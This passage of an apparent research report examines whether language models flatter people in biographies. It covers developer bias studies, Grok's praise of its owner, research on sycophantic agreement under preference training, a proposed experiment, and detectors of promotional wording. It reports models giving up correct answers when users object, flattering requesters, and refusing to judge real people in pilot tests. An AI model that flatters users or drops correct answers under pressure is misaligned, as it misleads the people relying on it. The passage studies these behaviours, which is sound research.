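The company that builds a model might influence a biography, as well as the person who requests it. The company chooses the training data, writes the model's rules and pays its raters, and these choices could lead the model to describe some people more favourably than others.

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, looked for such differences in how 19 models described 3,991 people of political relevance. All of these people had Wikipedia summaries in the six official languages of the United Nations, and the researchers questioned each model in whichever of those languages it supported. The procedure had two stages:

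- The first prompt was simply "Tell me about" and the person's name.
- In a new conversation, the same model read its own description, presented as something that "someone" had written, and rated what the writer probably thought of the person on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive.

For example, Claude wrote an account of Edward Snowden that covered both his leaks of documents about American surveillance and the criminal charges against him. It then rated the account neutral.

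The researchers chose this indirect method partly because models were reluctant to judge people. In pilot tests, models often refused when asked how they would evaluate someone morally. Attributing the description to an unnamed writer made refusals much less common. This is some of the most direct evidence that models of that period were cautious about real people, but it doesn't show that they avoided criticism more than praise, because a refusal withholds both.

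The ratings differed by language and by the developer's region. Chinese models answering in Chinese rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably than American models answering in English did, and rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists less favourably. Models from the same country also differed. Among American models answering in English, Google's Gemini gave more favourable ratings to people associated with progressive values, and xAI's Grok to those associated with national sovereignty.

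A general fear of lawsuits wouldn't produce this pattern, because it would soften descriptions of both activists and leaders. But the study's title goes further than its evidence. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try to identify causes, because most developers disclose too little about how they build their models. A Chinese company may have deliberately shaped how its model describes Hong Kong politicians, or it may have trained the model on more Chinese news. The ratings also share a limit with the favourability ratings of Grokipedia, because the researchers compared the descriptions with Wikipedia only to confirm that each was about the right person.

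A developer's influence seems clearer when the person described runs the company. In November 2025, users of the social network X shared replies in which Grok called Elon Musk, who runs its developer, xAI, fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and ranked him among the greatest minds in history. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning that people had worded their questions to trick the model.

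That explanation could be partly right, since users had good reason to try leading questions and share only the silliest answers. But leading questions can fully explain the answers only if Grok would have given the same ones about anyone. Putting another billionaire's name into the same prompts would have tested this. If Grok had also rated that person fitter than James, the cause would be its tendency to agree with leading questions. If it had done so only for Musk, something in its training or instructions must have been specific to him.

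Whatever the cause, it isn't caution about lawsuits, because a company wouldn't be sued for ranking its own chief executive below a professional athlete. The episode also doesn't show a general bias towards Musk's side, since politicians backed by his political action committee got no extra shift in Grokipedia.

### Living subjects and interested requesters

If legal caution affects tone, it should affect biographies of living people most. In the United States and Britain, nobody can sue for defamation of the dead, so a developer has less reason to discourage criticism of a politician who died in 1990 than of one still in office. Biographies of living people should therefore contain less criticism, and more praise if models replace the criticism with it. Writers tend to be kind about people who died recently, which would reduce this difference. Comparing living people with people who had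 similar records but died decades ago would avoid most of that problem.

If models write for the requester, their praise should change when the notes stay the same and only the user's identity changes. A model should praise Ellison more if the user writes "I'm Marta Ellison", "Ellison is my boss" or "Ellison is my mother" than if the user gives no reason for asking. It should praise Ellison least if the user is an auditor. When the user is Ellison, the praise also flatters the user, so the boss and mother examples are better for studying flattery of third parties.

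Such hints can also come from earlier conversations, which chatbots can now draw on. A user who described Ellison as a wonderful mentor in March might receive a warmer biography in June without mentioning it again. The new Model Spec tells models to use such context, though Mowshowitz notes that it also warns against overgeneralising from it. Researchers who test a model with no stored history could miss praise that ordinary users see.

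### Missing criticism and added compliments

Caution explains why a model would omit the audit better than it explains why a model would call Ellison "visionary". A model trained only to be cautious could write that Ellison led a pipe replacement programme and won a regional award, without adding any such praise. The browser summaries that Xia and colleagues studied are more like this cautious version, since they left out praise as well as criticism.

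Even when training doesn't reward praise, caution can still make praise more common if praise and criticism seldom appear in the same biography. Suppose a model starts out writing the four kinds of biography in the table below, and preference training subtracts 0.5 from the reward of any biography that mentions the audit. With β = 0.25, the formula for ideal training multiplies the probability of those biographies by exp(−0.5 ÷ 0.25), or about 0.135, and then rescales all the probabilities to total 100%.

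| Biography | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Praise, no audit | 25% | 44% |
| Plain, no audit | 25% | 44% |
| Praise and audit | 5% | 1% |
| Plain, with audit | 45% | 11% |

Mentions of the audit fall from 50% to 12%. The share of biographies with praise rises from 30% to 45%, although the training treated praise and plain writing alike. The training penalised criticism, and praise was more common in the biographies without criticism.

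However large the penalty, it couldn't raise the overall share of biographies containing praise above 50%, because only half of those that leave out the audit contain praise. If the model praised Ellison in 80% of its biographies, something else would have to be increasing the praise, such as a reward for warmth or a guess that the requester was a friend. If praise were equally common with and without the audit, the penalty wouldn't change its share at all.

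Length could add to the effect, because a model that leaves out the delay and the audit has more space to fill with praise.

Neither route explains the praise in a letter like Kelly's. The prompt gave only a name, age, gender and university, so a cautious model had no criticism to remove. The praise must have come from the genre, from preference training or from the reasonable guess that someone who asks for a reference wants a good one.

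## Tests that could separate the explanations

All three views predict that a model will praise Kelly in a reference letter, so the praise alone can't show which view is right. Researchers have to change one thing at a time and see how the praise changes. The table gives each view's predictions for five such changes. "Tuning" covers all the training that turns a base model into an assistant, including preference training.

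| Change | Genre view | Preference-training view | Caution-and-requester view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base or tuned model | The base model already praises people, and tuning adds little | Praise rises, mainly during preference training | Criticism falls, and praise rises if the requester seems to want it |
| Named genre | Praise varies widely, even in the base model, and matches human writing in each genre | Tuned models exceed human writers wherever judges like warmth | Praise varies only as far as the genre hints at the requester's wishes |
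| Living or dead subject, same record | More praise for the recently dead, as in obituaries | No difference, unless judges are kinder about the dead | Less criticism of the living |
| Identity of the requester | Little change, unless the identity hints at a genre | Little change, if judges simply like warm writing | Most praise for relatives and friends, least for an auditor |
| Favourable or unfavourable sources | Unfavourable facts reduce praise by making news a likelier genre | Tuned models praise more than base models with either kind of source | Models leave out or soften the unfavourable facts |

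Changing the requester is the best test of whether models write for the requester, because under the other two explanations it should have little effect. Comparing base and tuned models is the best test of the genre explanation. Comparing living and dead subjects is the weakest of the five tests, since kindness towards the recently dead and legal caution about the living could cancel out.

The views can all be true at once. A base model might learn to write "visionary" from press releases, preference training might amplify the habit, and the tuned model might then leave out the audit when Marta Ellison's daughter asks for the biography. A model probably also learns caution and attention to the requester from preference training, so more praise after tuning would fit two of the views. The useful question is how much of the flattery each one explains.

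### Base and tuned models in existing studies

The closest evidence on people comes from *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on models that are now obsolete. Meta gave base and tuned models short openings of Wikipedia sentences from a test set called BOLD, such as "Over the years, Isaac Hayes was able" (quoted in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, 2022). It scored each opening and its continuation with VADER, the word-scoring tool that Nghiem and colleagues used on summaries of CVs. The figures are simple averages of the scores for six groups of Americans: actors, actresses and four racial or ethnic groups.

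| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Llama 2 34B | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| MPT 7B | 0.35 | 0.33 |

The base models already wrote positively, as the genre view predicts. Tuning made all four Llama models more positive but hardly changed Falcon and MPT, so the effect seems to depend on how a developer tunes a model.

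In the largest Llama model, scores also rose for all 18 groups of occupations, from an average of 0.36 to 0.52, about twice the rise for people. Some of the occupation openings describe a job rather than a person, such as "A flight nurse is a registered". Caution about real people therefore can't be the whole explanation, as with Wikipedia's railway station.

These scores measure sentiment, not unsupported praise. Longer texts also tend to get more extreme scores, so part of the rise could come from longer continuations.

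#### Optimism about research proposals

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that tuning isn't the only source of favourable judgments, though it concerns research proposals, not people. The researchers asked models whether the methods in 1,099 machine-learning proposals were sound, and took the correct answers from expert reviewers' scores for the finished papers. On average, 12 models approved 74% of the weak proposals.

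Ho and colleagues also compared the base and tuned versions of one model, Qwen3.5 35B. The base version rejected 19.0% of weak proposals and approved 92.5% of sound ones, while the tuned version rejected 19.2% and approved 92.8%. If tuning had caused the optimism, the base model should have been stricter.

The base and tuned models differed more when they were instructed to reject any proposal that wasn't clearly strong. The base model approved only 3.4% of the sound proposals, while the tuned model approved 17.2%. This difference wasn't apparent under ordinary instructions, so an experiment on praise should use more than one prompt.

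The result comes from a single family of models, and its base models may already resemble assistants. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examined base models from five families and found that only an older Qwen model gave way to misleading hints about as often as tuned models do. Near-identical scores could therefore mean either that the optimism comes from human writing or that the base model picked it up from chatbot text.

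The same study has the closest evidence on unfavourable sources. Ho and colleagues took 100 sound proposals and replaced their datasets and measures with ones from an unrelated field, so that the experiments no longer tested the hypotheses. GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%, which shows that adverse facts can change a model's verdict when they are severe enough. But GPT-5.4 also rated one weak proposal highly even though it identified that the proposal lacked measurements of efficiency. A biography could likewise mention Ellison's audit and still call Ellison "visionary".

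#### Effects that differ by genre and developer

Tuning may not change every genre equally. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave models the first 500 words of human texts and compared the continuations with what the human writers wrote next. They scored the texts on six dimensions of style, such as how narrative or persuasive they were, but none of the dimensions measures praise.

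In English, base models often stayed closer to the human style than tuned ones did, and the base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest. The researchers also compared the chat version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a version that continues text. The two differed mainly in fiction and relatively little in press and academic texts. OpenAI had given the second version preference training too, so it isn't a true base model. Still, if praise follows the same pattern, a study that used only news reports would underestimate the effect of tuning.

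Tuning can also reduce a habit. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) counted em dashes in essays by 12 tuned models. The rate ranged from zero in Meta's two Llama models to 10.62 per 1,000 words in GPT-4.1, while published human essays averaged 3.23. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote 0.49 per 1,000 words, and the tuned version wrote none.

Freeburg concludes that a developer's tuning determines whether a habit like em dash use grows or shrinks. There is direct evidence that tuning can reduce it, but not much, since the base model wrote only four em dashes in 8,186 words. OpenAI hasn't released GPT-4.1's base model, so the evidence that tuning can increase it is indirect. If praise works the same way, one developer's tuning could remove compliments while another's adds more.

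### Open models with a checkpoint from each stage

Most developers release only the final model, or the base model and the final one. To find out which stage adds praise, researchers need a copy of the model from the end of each stage, called a checkpoint. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested three models that have a full set: OLMo 3.1 32B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. Each set has four checkpoints:

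- the base model
- the model after training on example answers
- the model after preference training, which in these cases uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers directly, without a separate reward model
- the final model, after further training on tasks with answers that a program can check

Nobody seems to have measured how warmly these checkpoints describe people. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) measured how much a small, older OLMo model favors stereotypes, which is quite different from favoring compliments. Preference training barely changed the overall score, which went from 0.591 after training on example answers to 0.599.

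The studies of agreement with users are more informative. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected. For OLMo 3 7B, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during preference training and then stayed about the same, while for Tülu 3 8B it fell slightly.

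Blank and colleagues traced much of the rise to how the developers made the pairs of answers. In about half of them, a large Qwen model had written the preferred answer and a very small one the rejected answer. The large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. OLMo learned this difference even though the pairs contained no examples of giving in. The rate was 35% when the researchers trained on that half alone, and 0.6% when they swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

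Praise could spread in the same way. If the model that writes the preferred answers calls more people "visionary", preference training could pass on the habit even when no judge likes the word and none of the pairs includes a biography. Researchers could test this by swapping the pairs, as Blank and colleagues did, and counting compliments in biographies.

Parikh provides the nearest evidence on how tuning changes a model's response to the requester. Parikh asked models about personal decisions, such as what to name a cat, and measured how much agreement rose over a neutral question when the user first stated a preference, such as "I've settled on Luna", and then asked whether Luna was the better choice. For OLMo 3.1 32B, this effect grew from 19 to 42 percentage points during preference training. A model that responds this strongly to a user's taste in names may also respond to a daughter's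 wish for a kind biography of her mother, but Parikh didn't test that.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would give the same notes to every checkpoint and count the unsupported praise. Researchers could write notes on 1,000 invented people like Ellison, so that no model could draw on memories of them, and vary three things:

- **Training stage:** the four checkpoints.
- **Genre:** an encyclopedia entry, a press release or a news report.
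- **Requester:** someone who gives no reason, the subject's daughter or an auditor.

With one text per person in each of the 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations, the experiment needs 36,000 texts. The facts about each person stay the same across combinations, so differences between people's records can't explain differences in praise between combinations. Scorers would compare each compliment with the notes without knowing which checkpoint wrote it.

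Invented people also make the other two changes easy. To compare living and dead subjects, researchers could move Ellison's career back fifty years and add a date of death. To make the notes favourable, they could delete the delay and the audit. Human writers should also produce some texts from the same notes, because the genre view predicts that base models will match them.

#### A worked example

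Suppose the experiment gives these invented results for requesters who state no reason. The first two rows show the share of texts that contain any unsupported praise.

| | Encyclopedia entry | Press release | Genre effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| Tuned model | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| Tuning effect | 10 points | 20 points | |

The genre effect in the base model is 40 − 10 = 30 points, which supports the genre view because it exists before any tuning. The tuning effect is 10 points for encyclopedia entries and 20 points for press releases.

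The interaction is the difference between the two tuning effects, which is why statisticians call this method difference-in-differences:

(60 − 40) − (20 − 10) = 10 points

If tuning had added the same number of points in both genres, the interaction would be zero and the tuned model would have praised people in 50% of press releases.

The same small reward for praise in both genres would produce the whole table, so the figures don't show that judges want praise more in press releases than in encyclopedia entries. Under the formula for ideal training, this reward multiplies the odds of praise, which are the share of texts with praise divided by the share without it. The odds rise from 10/90 to 20/80 for encyclopedia entries and from 40/60 to 60/40 for press releases, a factor of 2.25 in both cases. With β = 0.25, the reward gap would be about 0.2, which corresponds to judges choosing the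 praising version 55% of the time.

Suppose the subject's daughter asks for the encyclopedia entry. Praise rises from 10% to 12% in the base model and from 20% to 45% in the tuned model. The interaction is (45 − 20) − (12 − 10) = 23 points. The odds of praise also rise more in the tuned model, by a factor of about 3.3 compared with 1.2 in the base model. This result would support the view that tuned models write for the requester. If praise had risen just as much in the base model, the more likely explanation would be that people write more kindly for relatives and the model had learned to do the same.

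Interactions need large samples because they combine the uncertainty in four estimates. If the texts are independent, the margin of error for the 10-point interaction is about 5 points with 1,000 people. With 200 people it is about 12 points, so the experiment could easily miss the effect.

### Prompts, chatbot text and length

A base model continues documents, so it may respond to "Write a biography of Marta Ellison" with another instruction. Researchers would need to give it the opening of a document, such as the notes on Ellison followed by a press release heading and the words "Marta Ellison is". The opening must not contain praise, because one compliment can make the next more likely. To vary the requester, researchers could begin the document with an email in which Ellison's daughter asks for the biography.

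Milička and colleagues found that tuned models tended to summarise, rate or answer questions from a passage they were supposed to continue, so the researchers had to add an instruction. If only the tuned models receive an instruction, its effect can't be separated from the effect of tuning. The safest design is to give every checkpoint the same document, then test the tuned ones again in their normal chat format. The difference between the tuned models' two results shows how much the format matters.

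#### Chatbot text in the training data

If a recent base model has picked up chatbot phrases from its training data, the experiment would wrongly attribute them to human genres. Milička and colleagues regard the old base model davinci-002 as relatively free of chatbot text, and compare it to "pre-nuclear steel", made before atomic tests contaminated the air. They can't rule out such text in the training data of newer base models such as Llama.

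The example answers can cause the same confusion. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), some of the example answers for OLMo 3's standard assistant came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. If praise rises after training on these answers, the rise could therefore come from the GPT models' own preference training, passed on through their answers. One remedy is to train a small model only on text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, then tune it on example answers written by people.

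Each checkpoint also inherits the effects of earlier stages. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) deals with this by comparing five training paths, some of which skip a stage or reverse two stages. Researchers should also test several model sizes. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how varied OLMo 2's stories were. In the 7B model, training on example answers reduced variety more than preference training did (42.3% against 20.5%), but in the 13B model, preference training had the larger effect (25.6% against 14.9%).

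#### Length and extreme starting rates

Longer texts have more room for praise. If each sentence has a 5% chance of containing an unsupported compliment, independently of the others, 23% of five-sentence biographies and 64% of twenty-sentence biographies will contain at least one. A tuned model that merely wrote more would therefore appear to flatter people more.

Counting compliments per 1,000 words reduces the effect of text length but may not remove it. When Freeburg asked for essays of 5,000 words instead of 1,000, GPT-4.1's rate of em dashes rose from 11.51 to 14.03 per 1,000 words. Asking for a fixed length won't work well with base models, which don't reliably follow instructions.

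Researchers can cut all the texts to the same length before scoring them. In *Represented but misread*, a study of whether models recognise AI writing, Laubrock (2026) kept the first 25 words of each chat message and discarded shorter messages. Biographies would need a longer limit, and cutting them would remove closing phrases such as "lasting legacy", so a second analysis should compare complete texts of similar length.

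Very high or low starting rates can also hide an effect. In one version of Parikh's test, adding "right?" to neutral questions raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of agreement only from 91% to 95%. In another, it raised agreement from 56% to 85%. If a checkpoint already praises people in nearly every press release, changing the requester would likewise seem to have little effect, so a pilot study should look for genres in which the base model praises some people but not most.

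## Detecting promotional wording

The proposed experiment on Marta Ellison and 999 other invented people would produce 36,000 texts, more than a small team could read closely. Software can find words such as "visionary" much faster. But the biography alone doesn't show whether the notes support the praise, so someone still has to compare each flagged phrase with the notes.

### Learning from Wikipedia's corrections

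To train a classifier to detect promotional wording, researchers need examples of both promotional and neutral writing. Wikipedia's editors supply the promotional ones when they tag sentences as puffery, or "peacock" wording. The tag isn't meant for praise attributed to a source. An article may report that *Time* magazine called Bob Dylan a "master poet", because the reader can see who made the judgment.

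Bertsch and Bethard (2021), in *Detection of Puffery on the English Wikipedia*, collected 284 tagged sentences. Neutral sentences were harder to find, because Wikipedia has no tag for a sentence without faults. They tried three methods of finding them and tested each with a simple classifier based only on which words a sentence contains. They scored the classifier by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines precision (the share of flagged sentences that are puffery) with recall (the share of puffery that the classifier flags).

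- **A random sentence from the same article** gave an F1 of 0.542. Many of the supposedly neutral sentences contained phrases such as "widely acclaimed" that no editor had tagged.
- **A random sentence from a random article** gave 0.780, but the classifier had mostly learned about topics. Its strongest clues included "school", "diving" and "film".
- **A random sentence from an article on a similar subject** gave 0.658. The strongest clues included "great", "successful" and "impressive".

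Bertsch and Bethard chose the third method despite its lower score. A classifier trained on the second might have flagged a film director's biography as promotional even if it contained no praise.

They then trained RoBERTa, a small language model that uses a word's context. It reached an F1 of 0.726 from the words alone and 0.963 when the researchers also marked where each sentence had a citation. The same marks raised the simple classifier's score only from 0.658 to 0.680. The test set had just 57 sentences, so RoBERTa's large gain needs to be confirmed on more data.

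Citations helped with true statements that sound like boasts. Without citations, the simple classifier flagged a sentence saying that a woman had entered the Alabama Women's Hall of Fame in 1992, but with them it did not. Neither classifier checks the cited source, though, so an irrelevant citation could make an empty compliment look supported.

Chatbot biographies often have no citations, so the lower score better indicates how RoBERTa would do on them. Using words alone, RoBERTa had a precision of 0.630 and a recall of 0.853. If half the test sentences were puffery, it wrongly flagged about half of the neutral ones.

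Even the better version would make mostly false flags where puffery is rare. Its precision of 0.937 and recall of 0.989 imply that it wrongly flagged about 6.6% of neutral sentences. If 10 of 1,000 sentences were puffery, it would find nearly all 10 but also flag about 66 of the 990 neutral ones, so only 13% of its flags would be correct. If 200 of the 1,000 were puffery, about 79% of its flags would be correct. A classifier could therefore be useful for company profiles full of puffery but nearly useless for encyclopedia entries that contain very little.

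Bertsch and Bethard built a Wikipedia bot that reduced false alarms by flagging a page only if more than half of 15 randomly chosen sentences looked like puffery. This rule would miss a biography with two unsupported compliments in 15 sentences.

De Kock and Vlachos (2022), in *Leveraging Wikipedia article evolution for promotional tone detection*, found another way to keep topic from misleading a classifier. Their dataset, WikiEvolve, contains seven versions of each article from different points in its history, one with a promotional tone and six without. Since every version has the same subject, a classifier can't succeed just by learning that articles about films tend to be promotional. De Kock and Vlachos also adapted a training method so that a model could learn from two versions at once, which improved the accuracy of four model designs on WikiEvolve and on other data. But versions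 of an article can also differ in their facts, so a classifier could learn those differences as well as differences in tone.

### Tone Check and Revise Tone

Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, now uses a classifier of this kind to advise new editors. According to Wikipedia's Tone Check page, the tool uses BERT, the model on which RoBERTa is based, to look for "promotional, derogatory, or otherwise subjective language" in text that someone is about to publish. If it finds any, it prompts the writer to reconsider. Because the tool flags insults as well as praise, its warnings can't be used directly as a count of praise.

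The tool shows a warning only if the model's confidence reaches a threshold. The default is 0.8, and Wikimedia's technical documentation, *mw.editcheck.ToneCheck*, lists allowed values from 0.5 to 1. *Document Tone Check model confidence threshold configurability on mediawiki.org*, a task on Wikimedia's public tracker, Phabricator, reports that results at the default setting match volunteers' judgments 95% of the time. It also says that the threshold isn't the share of problems that the tool catches. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more promotional wording through.

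Tone Check may miss a lot of promotional wording. In an October 2024 analysis of English Wikipedia, 56% of the edits in which newer volunteers added content contained peacock words. In the first two weeks of a later trial on other Wikipedias, Tone Check appeared in only 9% of such edits (125 of 1,377), according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Report on Tone Check leading indicators*. The languages and methods differ, so the comparison is rough. Wikimedia's staff considered lowering the threshold to reach more edits, but decided not to change it mid-trial.

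The 2024 analysis also shows that the lack of a correction is poor evidence that a sentence is neutral. Other editors reverted only 22% of the edits with peacock words. That was 46.7% more often than they reverted edits without such words, which implies a rate of about 15% for those edits. A researcher who treated every surviving sentence as neutral would therefore train a classifier to accept much puffery.

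Tone Check supports 17 languages, including English, Arabic, Japanese and Latvian. Wikimedia Phabricator's *AI/ML Request* proposes collecting about 1,000 labelled examples for each new language, partly because each Wikipedia has its own rules about biased wording. Anyone using the model on speaker introductions or company biographies would also need to test it on labelled examples of those texts.

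#### What the trials measured

An A/B test of Tone Check began in September 2025 on the French, Japanese and Portuguese Wikipedias. Some inexperienced editors saw the warnings and a comparison group did not. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Run an A/B test to evaluate impact of Tone Check* lists three main outcomes: the share of edits that contained no biased language, the share that other editors left in place, and the share that writers went on to publish. The team planned to pause the test if the warnings reduced completed edits by 20% or more.

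Wikimedia Phabricator's *Offer Tone Check as default-on feature at partner wikis* made the release at the three Wikipedias conditional on the trial's outcome. The team planned the release for the week of 23 March 2026, and Phabricator lists the trial and the release as complete. The results therefore presumably satisfied the team, but the release doesn't show how much promotional wording the tool prevented.

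A related feature, Revise Tone, uses the model to find passages in existing articles that may be promotional and encourages newcomers to rewrite them. Wikimedia tested it on the Arabic, English, French and Portuguese Wikipedias until 9 July 2026. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Revise Tone Structured Task* reports that newcomers' completion rate was 38.7% higher than for the standard copyediting task, with no decrease in edit quality. Wikimedia then made the feature available to everyone on those four Wikipedias.

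This is a good result for a tool meant to help people start editing, but it doesn't measure the classifier's accuracy, since a newcomer could complete the task by changing "renowned" to "highly regarded".

### Why models detect bias poorly but remove it well

A researcher can give a chatbot Wikipedia's rules and ask it to apply them, which might make it a better detector than a small classifier. Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Like an AI*, tested this with Wikipedia's policy on writing from a neutral point of view. The paper appeared in May 2026, but Bayer and Bri (2026), in *LLMs and NPOV, 20 years of user blocks, Esperanto and Volapük Wikipedias*, point out that its first version dates from 2024 and that its models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral-Medium) are old.

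The test used sentences that Wikipedia editors had corrected for bias, along with the corrected versions. Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models label 300 texts, half biased and half neutral, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The prompts included Wikipedia's neutrality policy, the policy with extra detail about biased wording, or no definition of neutrality. They also came with or without ten labelled examples.

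Average accuracy was 58%, and the best combination of model and prompt reached about 64%. Giving a model the policy made no statistically significant difference. The models made different kinds of errors. GPT-3.5 labeled 83% of the texts biased without examples and 59% with them, Mistral-Medium tended to label biased texts neutral, and GPT-4's errors were balanced.

Because of such differences, a model's count of praise may depend more on which model is used than on the biographies. The models that rated politicians' articles for Vlahos and colleagues disagreed in a similar way.

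The models often relied on obviously subjective words. They correctly flagged a sentence praising a novel's "brilliant demonstration" of an idea and its "excellent characterization". But they also wrongly flagged a sentence that only reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. A similar detector might flag a summary that correctly attributed the word "visionary" to Ellison's employer.

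#### Removing the right words and many others

Ashkinaze and colleagues then told GPT-4 that each of 200 texts was biased and asked for a neutral version, using four kinds of prompt to produce 800 rewrites. On average, GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but the editors had removed only 37% of the words that GPT-4 removed.

This happened because GPT-4 removed more words than the editors did. Excluding very common words such as "the", it removed an average of 5.8 words per text, while editors removed 2.4. Deleting more text tends to catch more of the editors' words, and deleting all of it would catch 100%. If GPT-4 caught 79% of the editors' 2.4 words, that is about 1.9 words, or roughly a third of everything it removed.

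GPT-4 also added an average of 8.0 words, compared with the editors' 1.4. Some additions did not improve the text. In one case, an editor objected to calling a photographer "noted", and one of GPT-4's versions replaced the word with a longer phrase that was just as promotional. Telling the model to change only what was necessary helped, but it then missed more of the words that editors had removed. With the most restrained prompt, 47% of its removals matched the editors', and it caught 67% of the editors' removals.

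A model can have high recall when rewriting promotional text and still be poor at detecting it. The rewriting task starts from a text that is known to have a problem, so the model can remove every suspicious word. In detection, the model must decide whether there is a problem, and neutral texts may also contain suspicious words.

Suppose an editor changes "the visionary and respected engineer Marta Ellison" to "the respected engineer Marta Ellison". The dataset now lists the first phrase as biased and the second as neutral. A model that flags both adjectives would remove "visionary" when rewriting the first phrase, which counts as a success. It would also label the second phrase biased, which counts as an error, though by this report's definition "respected" is unsupported too.

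The 64% probably understates how well the models could recognise obvious praise, because some of their supposed mistakes may be problems that an editor overlooked or chose to leave. Ashkinaze and colleagues thought the models sometimes applied the policy more faithfully than the editors did, for example by removing the word "gimmick". But the models also missed biased texts that had no strongly subjective words, and mild praise of a person often has none.

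Ashkinaze and colleagues showed 147 Americans pairs of rewrites without revealing who wrote them. Participants judged GPT-4's version more neutral about 70% of the time, and more fluent 57% or 65% of the time, depending on the prompt. They weren't Wikipedia editors, and GPT-4 had often improved the grammar as well, which may have influenced their judgment of neutrality. A detector trained on such ratings might therefore score polished writing as neutral.

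Nobody seems to have published the same test with current models, which would probably do better. But the editors' inconsistent decisions limit how high any model could score, so a repeat should include a second set of labels from several editors working independently.

### Rules for deciding what counts as hype

One way to get more consistent labels is to give people explicit rules. Batalo, Shimomoto and Millar (2025), in *Hype or not?*, wrote rules for promotional adjectives in summaries of biomedical research grants. They chose 11 adjectives that describe research as new, such as "novel", "innovative" and "revolutionary", and took 50 sentences containing each. For every sentence, three researchers worked through these steps:

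1. Decide whether the adjective expresses a positive judgment. If it doesn't, as in "first step", it isn't hype.
2. Count it as hype if it is an exaggeration, such as "groundbreaking" or "unparalleled".
3. Count it as hype if removing it would barely change the meaning, but not if the sentence gives a reason for it.
4. Count it as hype if another word strengthens it, as in "truly novel".
5. Count it as hype if it appears alongside another promotional adjective, as in "innovative and creative leader".
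6. If the case is still unclear, consider whether the rest of the sentence is promotional.

The researchers initially disagreed about 119 of the 550 sentences. Chance-adjusted agreement between pairs of researchers ranged from 0.60 to 0.78. After discussion, they resolved all but 13 of the disagreements and discarded those sentences, and agreement rose to at least 0.94. The first figures better indicate how closely independent scorers would agree, because the later ones reflect discussion between the researchers.

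Of the remaining 537 sentences, 392 contained hype. The share varied by word, from 34% for "first" and 36% for "novel" to 82% for "innovative" and 100% for four words, including "revolutionary". A word list alone would therefore work well for "revolutionary" and badly for "novel".

Batalo and colleagues tested several classifiers on a fifth of the sentences. A version of BERT trained on the rest was right 86.1% of the time. A person who hadn't seen the rules scored 82.4%, and always answering "hype" would have scored 73.1%. BERT's lead over the person was about four sentences. GPT-4o mini scored 83.3% with a broad definition of hype but only 73.1% with a rating scale, so the wording of a prompt can matter as much as the choice of model.

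The second rule is the most relevant to praise of people. It labels "revolutionary" as hype even when the description is true. Batalo and colleagues acknowledge that the development of penicillin was revolutionary, but they argue that the word may still be promotional because it gives readers a judgment instead of letting them judge the research themselves. The rule is reasonable for grant applications, but it defines a fault of style, and "revolutionary" could be fully supported praise in a biography of one of penicillin's developers.

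The rules make the same kind of error with Ellison. The notes support "award-winning" in "a visionary, award-winning water engineer", but the fifth rule would count it as hype because it stands next to "visionary". The third rule might too, because the biography mentions the award again later.

### True praise and plain compliments

A detector can also miss praise that contains no promotional words. The four sentences below show the possible combinations of praise and promotional wording. The middle column is a prediction, not a test result.

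| Sentence | Would a wording detector flag it? | Do the notes support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ellison is an award-winning engineer. | Probably | Yes |
| Ellison is a visionary engineer. | Yes | No |
| Ellison led a pipe replacement programme. | No | Yes |
| Other engineers go to Ellison when they are stuck. | Probably not | No |

The last sentence is a stronger compliment than "award-winning" because it implies both skill and the respect of colleagues. It contains no superlative or emotional adjective, and it could well be true in a real biography. Only comparing it with the notes would show that the model had no basis for it.

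False flags and missed compliments can cancel out in a total. Suppose a set of biographies contains 55 unsupported compliments, 40 in promotional words and 15 in plain words. A detector that flags those 40, along with 15 supported expressions such as "award-winning", will report the correct total of 55, even though 15 of its flags are wrong and it has missed 15 compliments.

The detector's count becomes misleading when a model's style changes. If a developer trains the model to avoid whatever the detector flags, the model may replace "visionary" with sentences about grateful colleagues. The count would then fall, perhaps to zero, even though the biographies contained as much unsupported praise as before. Wikipedia's editors have noticed that newer chatbots use fewer obvious superlatives, so a falling count is weak evidence that models have become less flattering.

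A wording detector is most useful for choosing which sentences to check first. Researchers can compare all the flagged expressions and a random sample of the sentences the detector passed with the sources. If 2% of a sample of 1,000 passed sentences contain unsupported praise, the detector probably missed about 1,000 cases in a collection with 50,000 passed sentences.

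## Scoring praise against the sources

Unlike wording detectors, fact-checking methods compare a biography with its sources, but they usually discard opinions first or fail to distinguish them from factual errors. A measure of unsupported praise has to keep the praise and check it against the sources.

### FActScore

The best-known method for checking biographies is now mainly of historical interest, though many later ones copy its structure. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked three models for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Annotators split each biography into atomic facts, which are short statements containing one piece of information each, and checked every fact against Wikipedia. A biography's score is its factual precision:

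factual precision = supported atomic facts ÷ all atomic facts

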